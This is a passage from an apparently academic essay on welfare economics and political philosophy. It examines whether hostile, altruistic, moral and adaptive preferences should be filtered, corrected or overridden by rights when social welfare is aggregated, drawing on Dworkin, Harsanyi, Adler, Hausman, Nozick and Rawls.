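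Hart replied to this argument that leaving out the supporters' wishes is undercounting. Each of the twelve people has one wish about the place, and the sum includes each wish once, so ignoring the ten supporters' wishes denies them a full say. The law professor C. Edwin Baker similarly called the exclusion "half counting". Hart and Baker are right about the arithmetic. Including the supporters' wishes looks like counting Ann twice only to someone who has already decided that the place is none of the supporters' business, and Chang says that Dworkin's phrase "double counting" therefore begs the question. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

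### The Nazi's political preference

Dworkin's later argument concerns a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarians hold that everybody's preferences matter equally, so they must think the Nazi's view false and hope to see it defeated. Dworkin concluded that a utilitarian cannot consistently be neutral about the Nazi's preference in the way he is neutral between a taste for opera and a taste for football. Unlike those tastes, the Nazi's preference competes with utilitarianism because it is itself a view about whose preferences should count.

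Chang found two faults in this argument. First, it would exclude any preference that comes from a rival political theory, including a wish to see society arranged as Rawls recommended, and few people would class that wish with Nazism. Second, a person can consistently think a theory false and still count the wishes of those who believe it, as Kaplow and Shavell do with tastes for fairness. A utilitarian can try to change the Nazi's mind and still count the Nazi's disappointment as a loss until that succeeds.

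But Chang thinks such a utilitarian is in an awkward position. He would have to make some people's own lives worse to gratify others who believe a theory he considers false, because the theory is popular. He becomes partly a pollster, who finds out what is right by asking other people what they think is right. If 60% of a town came to believe in segregation, he would think better of segregation, although nobody had given him an argument for it.

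Baker preferred a narrower filter, which removes only preferences that deny people's equal worth. It would count the preferences of the ten people who like Ann and exclude the Nazi's. The philosopher Eric Rakowski thought this kind of filter inadequate. A person may believe that women should not do certain jobs, or that homosexuality is immoral, without thinking that women or gay men matter less than anyone else. Baker's filter could therefore still count that person's preference for severely restricting other people's lives.

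Chang defends Dworkin's broader exclusion on a different ground. If the point of utilitarianism is to consider everyone's interests with equal concern, then a preference that reflects unequal concern does not have the same standing as an ordinary interest. This applies to the white man's warmer feelings for other white people as well as the Nazi's theory, because both are partial, whether or not they are political. Rakowski objected that a utilitarian who excludes external preferences abandons the idea behind utilitarianism, but that depends on what the idea is. If right principles are those that self-interested people would choose without knowing who they would turn out to be, every preference should count, and the 102 people who are about to draw lots may agree to persecute the loser. If they are instead the principles of an observer with equal concern for everybody, the exclusion puts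 that idea into practice. Hart and Dworkin both wanted to treat people as equals, but Hart took this to mean giving everyone an equal say about everything, while Dworkin took it to mean giving everyone an equal claim to the means of living their own life.

### Why a discount does not protect the victim

A compromise would be to give hostile preferences less weight than others. Sen's rejection of welfarism required only this. But if enough people share a hostile preference, their combined weight can still outweigh the interests of a single victim.

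Suppose again that expelling one person costs that person 100 units and gives each of n hostile neighbours 1 unit. If each unit of hostile satisfaction has weight w, expulsion changes the total by

w·n − 100

and so raises the total once n is greater than 100/w.

| Weight on hostile satisfaction | Change in the total | Expulsion raises the total when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full) | n − 100 | there are more than 100 neighbours |
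| 0.1 | 0.1n − 100 | there are more than 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.001n − 100 | there are more than 100,000 |
| 0 (excluded) | −100 | never |

Chang concludes that a liberal theory has to exclude external preferences entirely. Another way to keep hostile preferences from adding up without limit is to cap their total weight. If satisfying them could never count for more than 50 units, no crowd could justify the victim's loss of 100. But a crowd could still justify a loss of 40, and whoever set the cap would have to explain why a loss of that size is acceptable.

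Even excluding hostile preferences entirely protects the victim only from hostility. Suppose the neighbours have nothing against him but want to turn his garden into a park, which would be worth 0.2 units to each of them. These are personal preferences, so they still count, and they outweigh his 100 units once there are more than 500 neighbours. A right against expulsion would protect him in this case too. Anyone who thinks the park justifies expelling him no better than hatred does must object to more than the neighbours' motives.

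### Kind wants as well as cruel ones

It seems perverse to exclude a mother's love for her child from the sum along with a Nazi's hatred. In his 1982 essay, Harsanyi had counted people's special concern for their families and friends among their personal preferences. An example from Bierbrauer helps explain why Harsanyi might have changed his mind. Albus, who wants to maximise total utility, divides a cake between two boys. Harry is generous and enjoys seeing Draco eat, whereas Draco is envious and suffers when Harry eats. Both feelings are reasons to give Draco more cake, so the division penalises Harry's generosity and rewards Draco's envy.

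Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose each boy's enjoyment of his own cake is the square root of his share, Harry gains half as much again as Draco enjoys, and Draco loses half as much as Harry enjoys. If h and d are the shares of Harry and Draco, the sum to maximise is

(√h + ½√d) + (√d − ½√h) = ½√h + 1½√d

which is largest when Draco gets nine-tenths of the cake. If Albus ignores Draco's envy but still counts Harry's kindness, Draco gets about 69%. Only when Albus ignores both do the boys get half each. A rule that removed only malicious preferences would therefore still penalise Harry for his good nature.

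The same reasoning applies to families. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two children who need it equally, one with many devoted relatives and the other an orphan. If the relatives' preferences count, the first child gets the dose. Under Dworkin's rule the children have equal claims, which is what most people expect of a hospital.

The exclusion is more controversial in tax policy. Bierbrauer describes a model by the economists Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning in which a bequest benefits both the child who receives it and the parent who cares about the child. Counting both benefits implies that the government should subsidise bequests. That conclusion no longer follows if the parent's altruism is left out.

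The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has a separate reason for leaving pure concern for others out of the count. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, distinguishes being made happier by another person's happiness from wanting that person to be happy for their own sake. Suppose a daughter would gain 10 units from a job abroad. Her father would be 2 units happier to see her do well, and he also wants her to succeed for her own sake, with a strength of 4 units. Ng would add the daughter's 10 units and the father's 2, for a total of 12. Adding the other 4 would count the daughter's gain more than once, because the father's pure concern is for a gain the total already includes.

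The distinction makes sense only if people want things for others for reasons other than their own pleasure. In his 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi argues that they do. He says that parents who make sacrifices for their children act mainly for the children's happiness, and that any happiness of their own is secondary.

Ng's rule and Dworkin's exclude different preferences. The relatives' grief at a child's death is unhappiness, so under Ng's rule it would still count in favour of giving that child the drug. The rule also does little to exclude malice. It would leave out a wish for someone's ruin that brings no pleasure, but count a neighbour's delight at seeing a family expelled. If each hostile neighbour's one unit measures happiness, the total for expulsion is still n − 100. Ng concludes that happiness is what ultimately matters and that preferences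 matter only as a guide to it.

### Wants for justice and complaints about income

Dworkin's rule also excludes people's wishes for justice. A white citizen who wants the law school to admit black students has an external preference, just as the segregationist does. Excluding that preference does limited harm to the black applicants, because their own wish to study law is personal and still counts in full. The harm is greater for people or animals whose own preferences aren't counted. If a government counts only the preferences of living human beings, the suffering of hens affects the total only through people who care about hens, and Dworkin's rule would exclude those people's concern too.

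Complaints about other people's incomes are hard to classify. Suppose burning some of a rich woman's money would reduce her satisfaction by 5 units and increase that of each of ten envious neighbours by 1 unit. If the envy counts, burning the money raises total satisfaction by 5 units, although nobody can buy anything more. Harsanyi and Dworkin would both exclude this envy, which seems right.

But a tenant may object to his neighbour's wealth because rich buyers have driven up the rent, and that is a personal preference about his own home. A nurse may resent a colleague's higher pay because the two do the same work. Her complaint is partly about her own wages and partly about fairness, so only part of it counts, and she probably couldn't say how much. Envy and a sense of injustice were just as hard to separate in the money-burning experiments.

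### Moral wants about one's own life

Some moral preferences concern mainly the person who has them. An ascetic, for example, lives on very little so that more will be left for others. Dworkin thought that such a preference was "parasitic upon external preferences" and might have to be left out of the count. Chang shows that this has an odd result. If the ascetic's reasons don't count, a planner can see only that he lacks food and furniture, and should try to get him to consume more. Environmentalists who sort their rubbish out of conviction would appear to be wasting their time, and the planner would have a reason to discourage them, even by coercion if the drawbacks were small enough.

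Kaplow and Shavell made the same criticism using an example of two opera singers. One performs for the money. The other wouldn't perform for the money alone, but she also enjoys pleasing an audience. If her wish to please others doesn't count, the burdens of her performance outweigh its benefits, and the theory implies that she shouldn't be allowed on stage.

Chang repairs Dworkin's distinction by asking whose life a preference is about, whatever its source. A moral, political or altruistic preference counts only as far as it concerns how its holder will live, not how others live or what they get. The ascetic's wish to eat less counts, but not his wish that his neighbours do the same. A mother's wish to spend her evenings teaching her son also counts, but not her wish that the city favour him over other children. Someone who objects to pornography on moral grounds can ask the city to keep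 it off public billboards, since that affects what he has to see, but not to stop others from viewing it at home.

The repair fits the liberal idea that people should decide for themselves what to value, but it also makes a prejudice easier to present as a personal taste. The homeowner can say that he has no view about where families of another religion should live and only wants a certain kind of street life for himself. His preference then sounds like that of the man who doesn't want to see pornography on billboards.

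Chang has a partial answer, because he separates preferences that are discriminatory in themselves from those that happen to favour some people. A liking for music benefits people with musical talent, but the listener isn't taking sides between people. A man who wants a quiet street may dislike having babies next door, but he would be content with a baby who never cried. The homeowner, however, would be satisfied only if the family of another religion left or gave up its religion. His preference is therefore about who the neighbours are, and Chang's filter should remove it even though the homeowner describes it as a wish about his own life.

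An official who applies this test has to know why people want what they want. The homeowner may tell the council that he is worried about parking, as some of his neighbours really are, and a vote against the family's planning application looks the same in either case. Dworkin defended rights because he accepted that democratic votes cannot separate personal from external preferences. A right to free expression, or to choose one's own sexual partners, forbids decisions that a majority would probably reach only because of what it wants for others. He thus ruled out certain decisions because nobody could remove the external preferences before the vote. It is a separate question whether a machine that infers motives from behaviour could do any better.

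### Where the filter comes from

Information about what people want cannot show which of their wants to ignore. Bierbrauer says that this is a normative question, which welfare analysis cannot answer. Goodin, who tried to find the answer in people's own preferences, allowed that a more thorough laundering of them might need ideals from elsewhere. Harsanyi's goodwill is such an ideal. If everyone in a society were malicious and content to be so, nobody's preferences would support excluding malicious preferences, but Harsanyi would still have the same reason to exclude them.

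Counting every preference relies on a moral premise, just as filtering does. Hare's premise about equal interests was a moral one, and he did not derive it from people's preferences. Anyone who adds up preferences must have some reason for doing so. If the reason is equal concern for persons, it is fair to ask whether hostile preferences fit that reason, and I don't see how a defender of counting every preference can avoid the question by appealing to neutrality.

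The concern about officials' discretion is a better reason for suspicion. Under Dworkin's rule, as Chang amends it, the planner in the 1950s could not have excluded gay men's wishes about their own relationships, because those wishes are personal and count in full, while the public's disgust is external and does not count. The planner doesn't need an opinion about which people are respectable, but he still has to use judgment in cases such as the nurse's pay and the homeowner's street.

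A filtered sum is still built from people's preferences, but it no longer depends only on how well off people are by their own standards. If the torturer's gain of 5 units doesn't count in Sen's example, the torture state scores 12 instead of 17, below the 15 for leaving things alone. The filter therefore ranks torture below the tax, although both leave each person with the same utility. Chang accepts that such a theory is no longer utilitarian, or even welfarist in Sen's sense, because the source of a person's utility matters as well as its amount. He still calls it consequentialist because it judges policies by the states of affairs they produce.

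Goodin would dispute part of this description. He argues that facts about why people want things are still facts about their utility, and that economists overlook these facts only because they reduce a preference to a place in a ranking. Even if we call what remains after laundering "utility", the hostile neighbours would still prefer the family to leave, and a town that lets the family stay gives them less of what they want. Bierbrauer compares this loss to the profit an insurance company loses because it may not charge men and women different premiums. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem also applies to the filtered sum, so that sum can conflict with a unanimous preference unless unanimity comes first, as in Chang's procedure.

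## Counting what people would want if they were better informed

Filtering leaves a harmful preference out of the count, while correction replaces it with what the person would want if he knew more and thought more clearly, and counts that. Suppose a homeowner wants no family of a certain religion on his street. A council that corrected preferences would ask whether he would still want this if he knew what such a family was like to live beside, and it wouldn't have to condemn him.

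### Manifest and true preferences

In his 1982 essay, Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from his true preferences. Manifest preferences are those his behaviour shows, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or emotions that impair his judgement. True preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thought only true preferences should count in the social sum. He regarded this as consistent with preference autonomy because the standard is still what the person himself would want.

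In his 1992 paper, Harsanyi renamed true preferences "informed preferences" and illustrated them with a patient called Ron. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, although medicine A would cure him and B would do nothing. He actually prefers B, but his informed preference is for A because he would ask for A if he knew the medical facts. Harsanyi also set aside "spurious" preferences, such as a man's compulsion to wash his hands dozens of times a day, which he would rather not have, and preferences that people talk themselves into and consider sophisticated.

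The philosopher Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, quotes Brandt's description of this process as repeatedly confronting the desire with relevant information "in an ideally vivid way". For example, a smoker may know the statistics on lung disease and still want a cigarette. Under Brandt's test, his craving is irrational if it would fade after he vividly pictured the hospital ward each time it came.

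Harsanyi rejected Brandt's test because of what it implies about addiction. Suppose a drug addict's craving would survive any amount of vivid reflection, but the addict concludes that he would be much better off without it. The test then classes the craving as rational. Harsanyi asked why the addict should let a psychological procedure overrule his own judgement when he could still try medication, hypnosis or behaviour therapy. Brandt could reply that the addict's wish to be free of the craving would also survive reflection, but if both desires pass, the test doesn't indicate which one a doctor should help to satisfy.

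### Where correction works well

Correction is most convincing when someone is wrong about how to get what he wants. Ron wants to recover, and his doctor can give him A without questioning that aim. Many political preferences are similar. Townspeople may support a dam because they expect cheaper electricity, while engineers may know that it will silt up in ten years. Taking their support at face value would give them something they don't want.

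Most addicts know what the drug does to them, so correcting their preferences takes more than supplying a missing fact. Harsanyi asks what the addict decides after careful thought, and treats a serious attempt to get medical help as evidence of that decision. On his view, two people with the same craving can be fully informed and still choose differently. Most patients who are dying in pain will want to keep taking painkillers even if they become dependent on them. But Harsanyi repeats a story about Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness and said, "I prefer to think in torment than not to be able to think clearly."

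Adaptive preferences, which are wants shaped by people's limited options, are a harder case. The social theorist Jon Elster's example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so a planner who counts his preferences will see no reason to give him a ladder. Sen argued that people in lasting poverty may learn to take pleasure in small mercies because hoping for more would only make them miserable. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable supply of clean water but didn't think of their condition as unhealthy until they learned otherwise from a government programme. A sum of actual preferences therefore favours people who have learned to expect more.

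Much of what Nussbaum's women lacked was information, so correcting their preferences for it would have helped them. This correction helps less when a person knows the facts but has given up. A widow may know that other women own land and still not want any, because wanting it has only ever brought her trouble. Harsanyi could say that resignation is not the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. That seems plausible, but it relies on a view about which states of mind are healthy, and the widow may regard her acceptance as wisdom.

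Harsanyi suggests that we can also find out what someone would want by looking at what other knowledgeable people want. If most people who have experienced some benefit value it highly, we can usually assume that a person who shows no interest in it would value it too if she knew more. He makes an exception for people who couldn't take full advantage of the benefit, such as a person who lacks the education to enjoy great literature. This exception could defeat the purpose of counting informed preferences when people have been deprived. A woman whose parents kept her out of school would get little from a library, so her informed preference might be for something else.

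Harsanyi's discussion of caviar suggests a way round this. The philosopher James Griffin had described a person who dislikes caviar but would love it after training his palate. Harsanyi replied that this person's informed preferences include a strong liking for caviar with a trained palate but none for caviar without one. Similarly, a planner should ask whether the woman would want schooling and a library together, not just whether she would want the library as she is now.

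### The objection from paternalism

Anyone who corrects other people's preferences claims to know what those people want better than they do. History gives plenty of reason to distrust such claims, including those that husbands have made about their wives and that colonial officials have made about their subjects.

Harsanyi replies that what is good for someone is a separate question from what others may do about it. He thought a democratic society could use force to stop people from harming themselves only if the damage would be "utterly intolerable" or if innocent bystanders would be seriously harmed. But others may still refuse to help, for example by not buying an alcoholic another drink, even though they may not forcibly stop him from drinking. On this view, correcting people's preferences mostly affects what a government subsidises or provides, and leaves people free to make their own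 mistakes.

He also limited the grounds for correcting someone's preferences. In his example, Peter could become either a mathematician or a historian, and he chooses history. An observer can argue that Peter chose against his own informed preferences because he overestimated his ability as a historian or his chances of getting a job. But the observer cannot argue that Peter chose wrongly because mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, if Peter does not want to be guided by such rankings.

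This addresses the worry that a corrector will impose his own tastes, but a corrector can also be wrong about the facts. Harsanyi admits in a note that nobody has direct access to "correct information". A corrector can only ask what Peter would want if Peter shared the corrector's beliefs. Two correctors with different beliefs will therefore attribute different informed preferences to him. When Peter applies the definition to himself, he uses his own best information, so his informed preferences match his actual ones. In practice, then, only someone else, or Peter at a later date, can find a factual mistake in Peter's preferences.

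There may also not always be a true preference to find. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without them. They argue that this approach assumes each person contains a rational agent with stable preferences, which are distorted by a faulty psychology. Suppose a shopper buys whichever of two soups is at eye level. She knows what is in both and what they cost, so she has no false belief to correct. If she would still choose by position however much she learned, no fact about her settles which soup she truly prefers. Their criticism has little force in Ron's case, because he has a clear aim that he would recognise as his own.

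### Whether correction removes malice

Some hatred depends on false beliefs. The homeowner may think that families of a certain religion bring burglars, and he may drop his objection when he learns that they don't. Correcting his belief then has the same effect as filtering out his objection, and he would have no cause to complain, because he would agree with the result.

Whether this is enough depends on how many people stop being hostile. Suppose again that expelling one person would leave that person 100 units worse off and each of 150 hostile neighbours 1 unit better off. If 60 neighbours would stop being hostile once they knew the facts, the remaining 90 would gain less in total than the victim would lose. If only 40 would, the remaining 110 would still gain more than the victim would lose, so expulsion would still be justified by the total.

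Hostility can also survive without a false belief. According to Harsanyi, we learn many of our likes and dislikes through unconscious association. A man who had a cruel teacher may, years later, resent a stranger who has the same accent. He doesn't believe the stranger is cruel, so telling him the truth about the stranger may not change how he feels. Brandt's repeated, vivid reflection might work better, since it is meant to weaken such associations. But Harsanyi expected even informed preferences to differ between people because of their experiences and the social influences on them, and a childhood among bigots is one such influence.

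Vivid information about a victim's pain may even strengthen a sadist's desire, because the pain is what he wants. Someone who hurts others out of carelessness, by contrast, may stop once he clearly pictures their pain.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, modelled on the cruel Roman emperor, whose aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. This Caligula has no false beliefs, his plans are consistent, and he reasons calmly about how to carry them out. Sharon Street argued that such "ideally coherent eccentrics" are possible. When we imagine them in full detail, she said, they look less like people who have made a mistake and more like creatures very different from us. On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own attitudes, so a consistent Caligula would have reason to torture, though this doesn't commit the rest of us to letting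 him.

Gibbard's Caligula could meet all three of Harsanyi's conditions, which concern facts, reasoning and state of mind, so correcting his preferences might not remove his cruelty. Harsanyi allowed that sadism may be among a person's true preferences, which is why he excluded antisocial preferences as a separate step. Classing Caligula's cruelty as spurious wouldn't help either. It isn't a compulsion he would like to lose, and calling it an illness merely because it is cruel would be a moral judgement presented as a diagnosis.

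### The Kantian reply

Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant deny that Caligula could be fully rational. Christine Korsgaard argues that a person who acts for a reason must regard his aim as worth pursuing because he, a being who can set aims, has chosen it. He must therefore value the capacity to set aims. His victims also have that capacity, so he is inconsistent if he values it in himself but disregards it in them.

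Caligula can accept the early steps of the Kantian argument and reject the last one. He can say that his capacity to choose gives him reasons to pursue his aims, and that his victims' capacity to choose gives them reasons to pursue theirs, including the aim of stopping him. To refute him, a Kantian has to show that a reason for one person must also be a reason for everyone, without assuming that other people matter, because that is what the argument is meant to prove.

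The philosopher Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would converge on the same desires, because a desire is justified only if other people could also see the justification. Adler objects that people can understand each other's justifications without having to change their own desires. For example, one person might prefer Renaissance painting and another modern painting, each because the preference fits the values they have had since childhood. To rule this out, Smith needs the stronger claim that rational people may not use the word "my" in justifying what they want. Adler thinks people can reasonably accept or reject that claim. Many economists and decision theorists require only that preferences be consistent. On their account, a person can rationally want a saucer of mud or, in Hume's example, prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

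A proof of convergence would establish that all rational people want the same things, but not what those things are. A Kantian needs a proof that they would all reject cruelty. If someone supplied one, correcting people's preferences would remove the malicious ones without a separate filter.

### When ideal advisers disagree

Some theories in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about, hold that one thing is morally better than another because a group of idealised advisers would prefer it. The advisers are well informed, rational and impartial, and the theories count only their moral preferences, not their wishes for their own lives. Adler considers what happens to these theories if the advisers' preferences don't converge. The same question arises for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for a machine to act on what humanity would want if it knew more.

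Impartial people can disagree. In one of Adler's examples, Sarah ignores her own position in society and still favours much higher taxes, because equality fits the values her parents taught her. An equally impartial adviser with a different upbringing might put more weight on total well-being. Adler expects little disagreement over some choices, such as how to rank torturing no babies, ten or 100,000, but much more over whether a moderate injury is worse than a substantial loss of liberty. Where the advisers disagree, somebody still has to combine their rankings, so idealising preferences does not remove the problem of aggregation.

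Adler then asks which rule could combine them. He assumes the following:

- If every adviser prefers x to y, x is better, and if every adviser ranks x at least as high as y, x is at least as good.
- The rule gives every adviser equal weight.
- The comparison between x and y depends only on how the advisers rank those two.

He also lets the final ranking have gaps, so that for some pairs of options, neither is better and they are not equally good. If there are more than two options and the advisers might disagree in any way, only one rule satisfies these conditions. Under this rule, which Adler calls the Unanimity Rule, x is at least as good as y exactly when every adviser ranks x at least as high as y.

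Majority voting fails because its results can form a cycle. If three advisers rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting works if the possible disagreements are limited enough to prevent such cycles. But Adler shows that limiting disagreement this way doesn't solve the problem if the advisers might disagree in any way on enough other questions and the rule must treat the same pattern of rankings alike on every question.

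The Unanimity Rule lets a single eccentric block a ranking that everyone else accepts. If 99 advisers think a town without torture is better than a town with it, and one thinks the reverse, the rule ranks neither town above the other. The requirement of impartiality would exclude a Caligula who wants only other people to suffer, but it might not exclude one who wants everybody to suffer, himself included.

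Adler notes that a theorist who thinks the rule leaves too many options unranked could let the comparison of x and y also depend on how the advisers rank other options. The theorist could instead add up the strength of the advisers' preferences, as Harsanyi's sum does for individuals, but Adler doubts that this makes sense for moral preferences. People say that curing Ron's headaches would do more for him than a bigger television, but it would be strange to say that Ron should give to Oxfam instead of Greenpeace because this would bring him more moral satisfaction.

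### When people correct one another

Real societies have no ideal advisers, and their members think that some of their neighbours' preferences are wrong. Segal and Zhou (2026) begin with this problem in *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*. People may refuse to have their preferences added to others they consider harmful, inefficient or immoral. They may still compromise with someone who agrees that a preference is wrong but thinks society should accept it. So each person has a view about how everyone's preferences should count, and society has to combine these views.

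Segal and Zhou describe two ways to combine people's corrected preferences. In the first, each person corrects everyone's preferences and combines them into an overall view, and society then combines these views. In the second, society takes one person at a time, combines everybody's views about that person's preferences, and then combines the resulting corrected preferences. Segal and Zhou prove that if both methods give the same social ranking, the rule must add up the corrected utilities, though it may first transform each one, for instance by taking its square root.

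An invented example shows how the order can matter. Ann and Bob share a workshop, and each despises the other's religion. Sharing gives each of them 2 units of utility, and splitting the workshop in two would give each of them 3. Without the hostility, each would get 6 from sharing. Ann considers her own feelings justified and Bob's bigoted, so she corrects his utility from sharing to 6 and leaves hers at 2. Bob does the opposite. Sharing then looks like this:

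| | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's view | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Bob's view | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Average of the two views | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Splitting gives 3 in every cell, so its sum is 6 and its lowest value is 3. If the rule adds people's utilities and averages the two views, sharing wins by 8 to 6, whichever step comes first. If the rule instead looks at the worst-off person and averages the views, the order matters. If Ann and Bob each find the lowest utility first, they each arrive at 2 for sharing, and splitting wins with 3. If society averages their views first, Ann and Bob each get 4 from sharing, and sharing wins.

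Taking the lowest number at both stages would also give the same answer in either order, but the lowest number isn't a sum. The theorem must therefore rest on a further condition that rules out this method, such as a requirement that raising any one corrected utility always raises the overall value.

Ann and Bob would both rather split the workshop, but sharing it has the higher corrected sum. A supporter of correction can reply that their agreement comes from two preferences that shouldn't count in full. Kaplow and Shavell would object that the rule makes everybody worse off, and Chang's procedure would let Ann and Bob split the workshop.

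### When most of the correctors are prejudiced

Segal and Zhou's theorem, like Harsanyi's, concerns the form of the rule and does not settle what goes into it. In the workshop, Ann's correction of Bob cancels half of his hostility because there is one person on each side, but a despised minority is outnumbered by the people hostile to it.

Suppose that n neighbours want to expel one person, on the usual figures of 1 unit gained by each neighbour and 100 lost by the victim. The neighbours see nothing wrong with their hostility and count it in full, while the victim counts it as zero. If society averages the views of all n + 1 people and adds the results, expulsion changes the total by

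n²/(n + 1) − 100

This is positive once there are 101 neighbours, exactly as it was when nobody corrected anything.

The neighbours may also correct the victim, saying that she would be happier among her own people and that her real loss is only 40 units. If society averages their view with hers, expulsion comes out ahead with just 43 neighbours. She would have been safer if society had taken everyone's preferences as they were.

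A tolerant majority doesn't necessarily protect her either. Suppose 500,000 people in a country of five million are hostile to one person, and everyone else thinks that such hostility should count for nothing. Averaging the correctors' views gives each unit of hostility a weight of a tenth, which leaves a total of 50,000 units against the victim's 100. Chang's point about ratios of persecutors to victims applies here too, since averaging discounts hostility without excluding it. Adopting the majority's correction instead of the average would protect the victim in this country, but not in one where most people are prejudiced.

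Allowing only well-informed and impartial people to act as correctors might not exclude fanatics. Hare described a Nazi who would want to be killed himself if he turned out to be Jewish. He applies his principle to everyone, and he may have no false beliefs about what following it would do to people. A test of information and consistency would let him correct other people's preferences. To keep him out, a society would have to object to what he wants, which requires the same kind of moral judgement as a filter does.

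## Views on which preferences are not the foundation

Filtering and correction protect people from hostile neighbours by changing which preferences go into the sum. Neither helps a man whose neighbours want to turn his garden into a park if they know all the facts and bear him no malice. Some philosophers conclude that collective decisions should begin with what is good for people, with people's rights or with principles of justice, rather than with a sum of preferences.

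### Preferences as evidence

Governments often compare policies by cost-benefit analysis, which measures a benefit by what people would pay for it. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson thought welfare economics needed to treat preferences only as evidence of what is good for people. That evidence is reliable if people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hausman and McPherson rejected a stronger defence of cost-benefit analysis, which holds that a person's welfare consists in getting what they prefer. People's preferences are not always self-interested, and false beliefs may lead even a self-interested person to prefer what is worse for them.

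Hausman (2012) argues that satisfying even informed and rational preferences is not what makes a life go well. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man meets a seriously ill stranger and wants her to recover. Years later she does, but he never hears of it. He got what he wanted, yet his own life seems no better. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the opposite view, that satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare and is not merely evidence of it.

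Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out Hausman's conditions for treating people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what is good for them, and aim at their own well-being when they choose. A mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger meets the first two conditions but not the third, so her choice is little evidence of what is good for her.

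A spiteful preference can fail the third condition in the same way. An office worker who would give up a day's pay to stop a colleague's promotion may be aiming at her loss rather than his own good. A planner can ignore his wish without judging it wicked. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), Hausman argues that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are poor evidence of welfare.

This could change the result of a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose 4,000 residents would each pay £50 to have a hostel for refugees moved across town, a total of £200,000. If the move costs £150,000, it passes an analysis that counts these sums in full. But suppose £10 of each resident's £50 reflects a wish for a quieter street, and £40 a wish to make life harder for refugees. Then only £40,000 is evidence of a benefit to the residents, which is less than the cost of the move, so the hostel should stay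 where it is.

Malice that people enjoy is harder to exclude on the evidential view. If the office worker expects to be delighted by his colleague's disappointment, and acts for the sake of that delight, he may meet all three conditions. Hausman decides when the conditions hold by appealing to platitudes, claims about well-being that almost everybody accepts, and one of these is that enjoyment contributes to well-being. The evidential view therefore excludes joyless spite, as Ng's rule does, but Hausman needs another reason to exclude enjoyable cruelty. He has one, because he thinks that rights and justice, as well as welfare, matter to policy.

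Hersch objects that platitudes support other measures of well-being as much as they support preferences. A government could use surveys of life satisfaction, or figures for life expectancy, literacy and crime. If residents would pay more for a road than for a park, but parks do more for their reported satisfaction, the evidential view gives no reason to build the road. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also doubts that the appeal to evidence fully solves the problem. Both criticisms threaten cost-benefit analysis more than the treatment of spite, because a planner who is unsure whether to trust preferences or surveys still has no reason to treat a joyless wish for someone else's loss as evidence of anybody's good.

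### Rights that limit what a society may weigh

The man with the garden needs a different kind of protection, since his neighbours really would benefit from a park. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that people's rights come before any collective ranking. In a passage Chang quotes, Nozick says that people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and that a society may use its ranking only to choose among the remaining possibilities. Suppose a council could build its park on one of four public plots or on the man's garden. Nozick would have the council rule out the garden and then ask which of the public plots people prefer.

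The neighbours' motives make no difference to this procedure, so the council need not work out whether they want a park or want the man gone. The procedure also partly answers Goodin's complaint that rights come too late, because Nozick's council never weighs the man's garden against the neighbours' preferences.

We still have to say what the rights protect people from. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century liberal, thought a society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. If the distress of prejudiced people counts as harm, this principle no longer protects anyone the majority finds distressing. To keep that protection, we have to explain why the distress isn't harm, or why it isn't the kind of harm that matters.

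The philosopher T. M. Scanlon wrote that when people's interests conflict, we ask why the benefits are desirable rather than compare how strongly each person feels. A man may care more about buying a telescope than about eating properly, but he has a stronger claim on a stranger's help with food. Scanlon thought that society could refuse to satisfy antisocial preferences, which "have no claim on us", without denying that satisfying them would be good for the people who have them. Hausman's view cannot easily rule out that the office worker would benefit from his colleague's disappointment. Scanlon can grant that he would and still give the benefit no weight against her.

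Strict rights can block even very beneficial decisions. If the garden were the only possible site for a hospital that would save many lives, Nozick's council would still have to rule out building there. A more moderate defender of rights could let the right give way when enough is at stake. But if the neighbours' hatred counts towards what is at stake, a large enough crowd can again expel one person. A moderate therefore needs both a threshold and a view about which interests count towards it.

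### Rawls on wants that conflict with justice

Rawls made the exclusion of such interests part of the foundations of his theory. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their position in it. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, then require fair equality of opportunity and allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he compared people's positions by their primary goods instead of their welfare. Primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, are useful to people whatever else they want from life.

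People may pursue whatever they like within these principles, but a want that can be satisfied only by breaking them has no value and cannot be weighed against anyone's claim. Chang cites Rawls's remark that, under classical liberal doctrine, an abhorrence of other people's religious or sexual practices has "no weight" when we assess their conduct. On Rawls's view, the hostile neighbours' wish to expel the victim therefore has no weight against her liberty.

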